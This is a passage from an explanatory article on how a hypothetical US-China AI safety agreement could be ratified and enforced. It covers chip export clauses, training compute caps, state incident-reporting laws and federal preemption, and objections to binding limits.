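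With a congressional-executive agreement, both houses could approve the text and change domestic law in a single bill. No fast-track law is in force, so senators could try to amend the bill. The House might be receptive to some of the terms. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on its committee on China, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

On either route, the chip clause could drive away Democrats such as Schumer, Warren and Kim. The three held a joint news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi during the dispute over chip controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Many Republicans also support tighter controls. Senators might accept sales of H200s but not Blackwells, and China would then have to decide whether H200s were enough.

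They might also insist on approving every change to the training cap, as they did for amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues propose letting an international official lower the cap immediately for up to 30 days. Such a change might bind the United States internationally without binding American companies. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress could avoid this problem by letting a federal agency adopt a lower cap through regulation.

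A sole executive agreement suits the first clause, since presidents set up the hotline with Moscow without a vote in Congress. It could also cover chip sales that existing law allows. If a president agreed to all five clauses this way, the first American company to exceed the cap could put the United States in breach, and the president would have no clear legal means of stopping the company.

The fourth route would let the president start at once and leave domestic enforcement to Congress. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar sequence. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and secure communication channels, later give each other advance notice of large training runs, and then negotiate verified limits. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

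The weakness of this route is that American companies would still face the statutory cap if China abandoned its promise. Congress would probably let the president suspend the cap in that case, but a later president who opposed the cap could use the same power to end it in a day. Requiring a waiting period or evidence from inspectors would make that harder.

Under all four routes, a new president could stop issuing chip licences within hours but could not recover chips already in China. Khawam reports that the January rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so these chips would be enough for almost nine data centres at the reporting threshold. Selling the chips in instalments, each after a round of inspections, would limit what the United States could lose if China broke the agreement.

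### State AI laws and federal preemption

Some states already collect the information that the first clause depends on. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Federal law imposes no general duty of this kind, so California could learn of an incident before the White House does. Because of the ban on commandeering, Washington could ask the states for these reports but probably could not make them help run the notification system.

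Trump wants a single national standard for AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law, but Congress can override one by statute, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, because some of the provision's supporters gave it up only after a compromise had collapsed.

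An AI agreement would override conflicting state laws if it took the form of a statute or a self-executing treaty provision. A sole executive agreement might also override them, as in *Garamendi*, but a political commitment would not.

Most state laws would not conflict with the hypothetical agreement. A company can report the same incident to both California and the federal government, and a stricter state limit on training would not cause the United States to exceed the agreement's cap. However, a state law that forbade companies to show their records to foreign inspectors would be an obstacle.

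Congress would find it harder to decide whether the implementing statute should replace state laws altogether or only set a minimum that states may exceed. Republicans could demand full replacement in return for their votes, much as Kyl demanded money for nuclear weapons. That concession might lose as many Democratic votes as it gained Republican ones.

### Objections to binding limits

McBride and Thierer argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They expect authoritarian governments to cheat on such limits and use the time to catch up.

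Scher and colleagues also assume that the two governments will not trust each other, but think the largest violations would be hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 H100s takes up a lot of land and uses as much power as a small city. Chip supply is easy to monitor because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Yet they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for one to ten secret data centres at the reporting threshold. The invented agreement admits inspectors only to declared sites, so it would depend on intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones. A right to inspect suspected sites would make it much stronger.

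McBride and Thierer also doubt that companies would give inspectors the access they need to models, data and code. This is a serious problem for Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires companies to hand over training code and give supervised access to data before medium-sized training runs. Inspectors enforcing a simple cap would need less access. They could estimate a data centre's computation from its power use and network traffic, though they would probably also need some of its records. Monitoring chips remotely would be less intrusive, but the secure hardware it requires may take two to five years to develop.

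A fixed cap also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run at the cap could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation when the agreement began. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research as well.

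Research limits would raise the free speech problem that McBride and Thierer warn about. American law already treats some privately discovered information about nuclear weapons as secret. The courts never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

Trump's main objection is that the United States would give up its lead. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would do this. They think even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction justifies it, but people who consider the risk much smaller have little reason to agree.

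The invented agreement would burden American companies less, because they could keep training models below a much higher cap. It would also prevent less, because it would not restrict how anyone uses existing models, including for AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not capable enough for unrestricted use to matter much, but warned that more capable ones would require more invasive controls. Models have improved greatly since then.

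Critics of chip sales would object to the fifth clause in particular. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Khawam, doubt that American officials can verify who uses the chips, because buyers can redirect them once they are in China. As White House AI adviser, David Sacks defended the sales by arguing that the United States keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips. The inspection clause could partly address the critics' concern if the United States sold chips only to data centres that its inspectors could visit. But China may not value the chips enough to accept that condition. In 2025 it told its companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, and when Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 that December, it told them to pause their orders.
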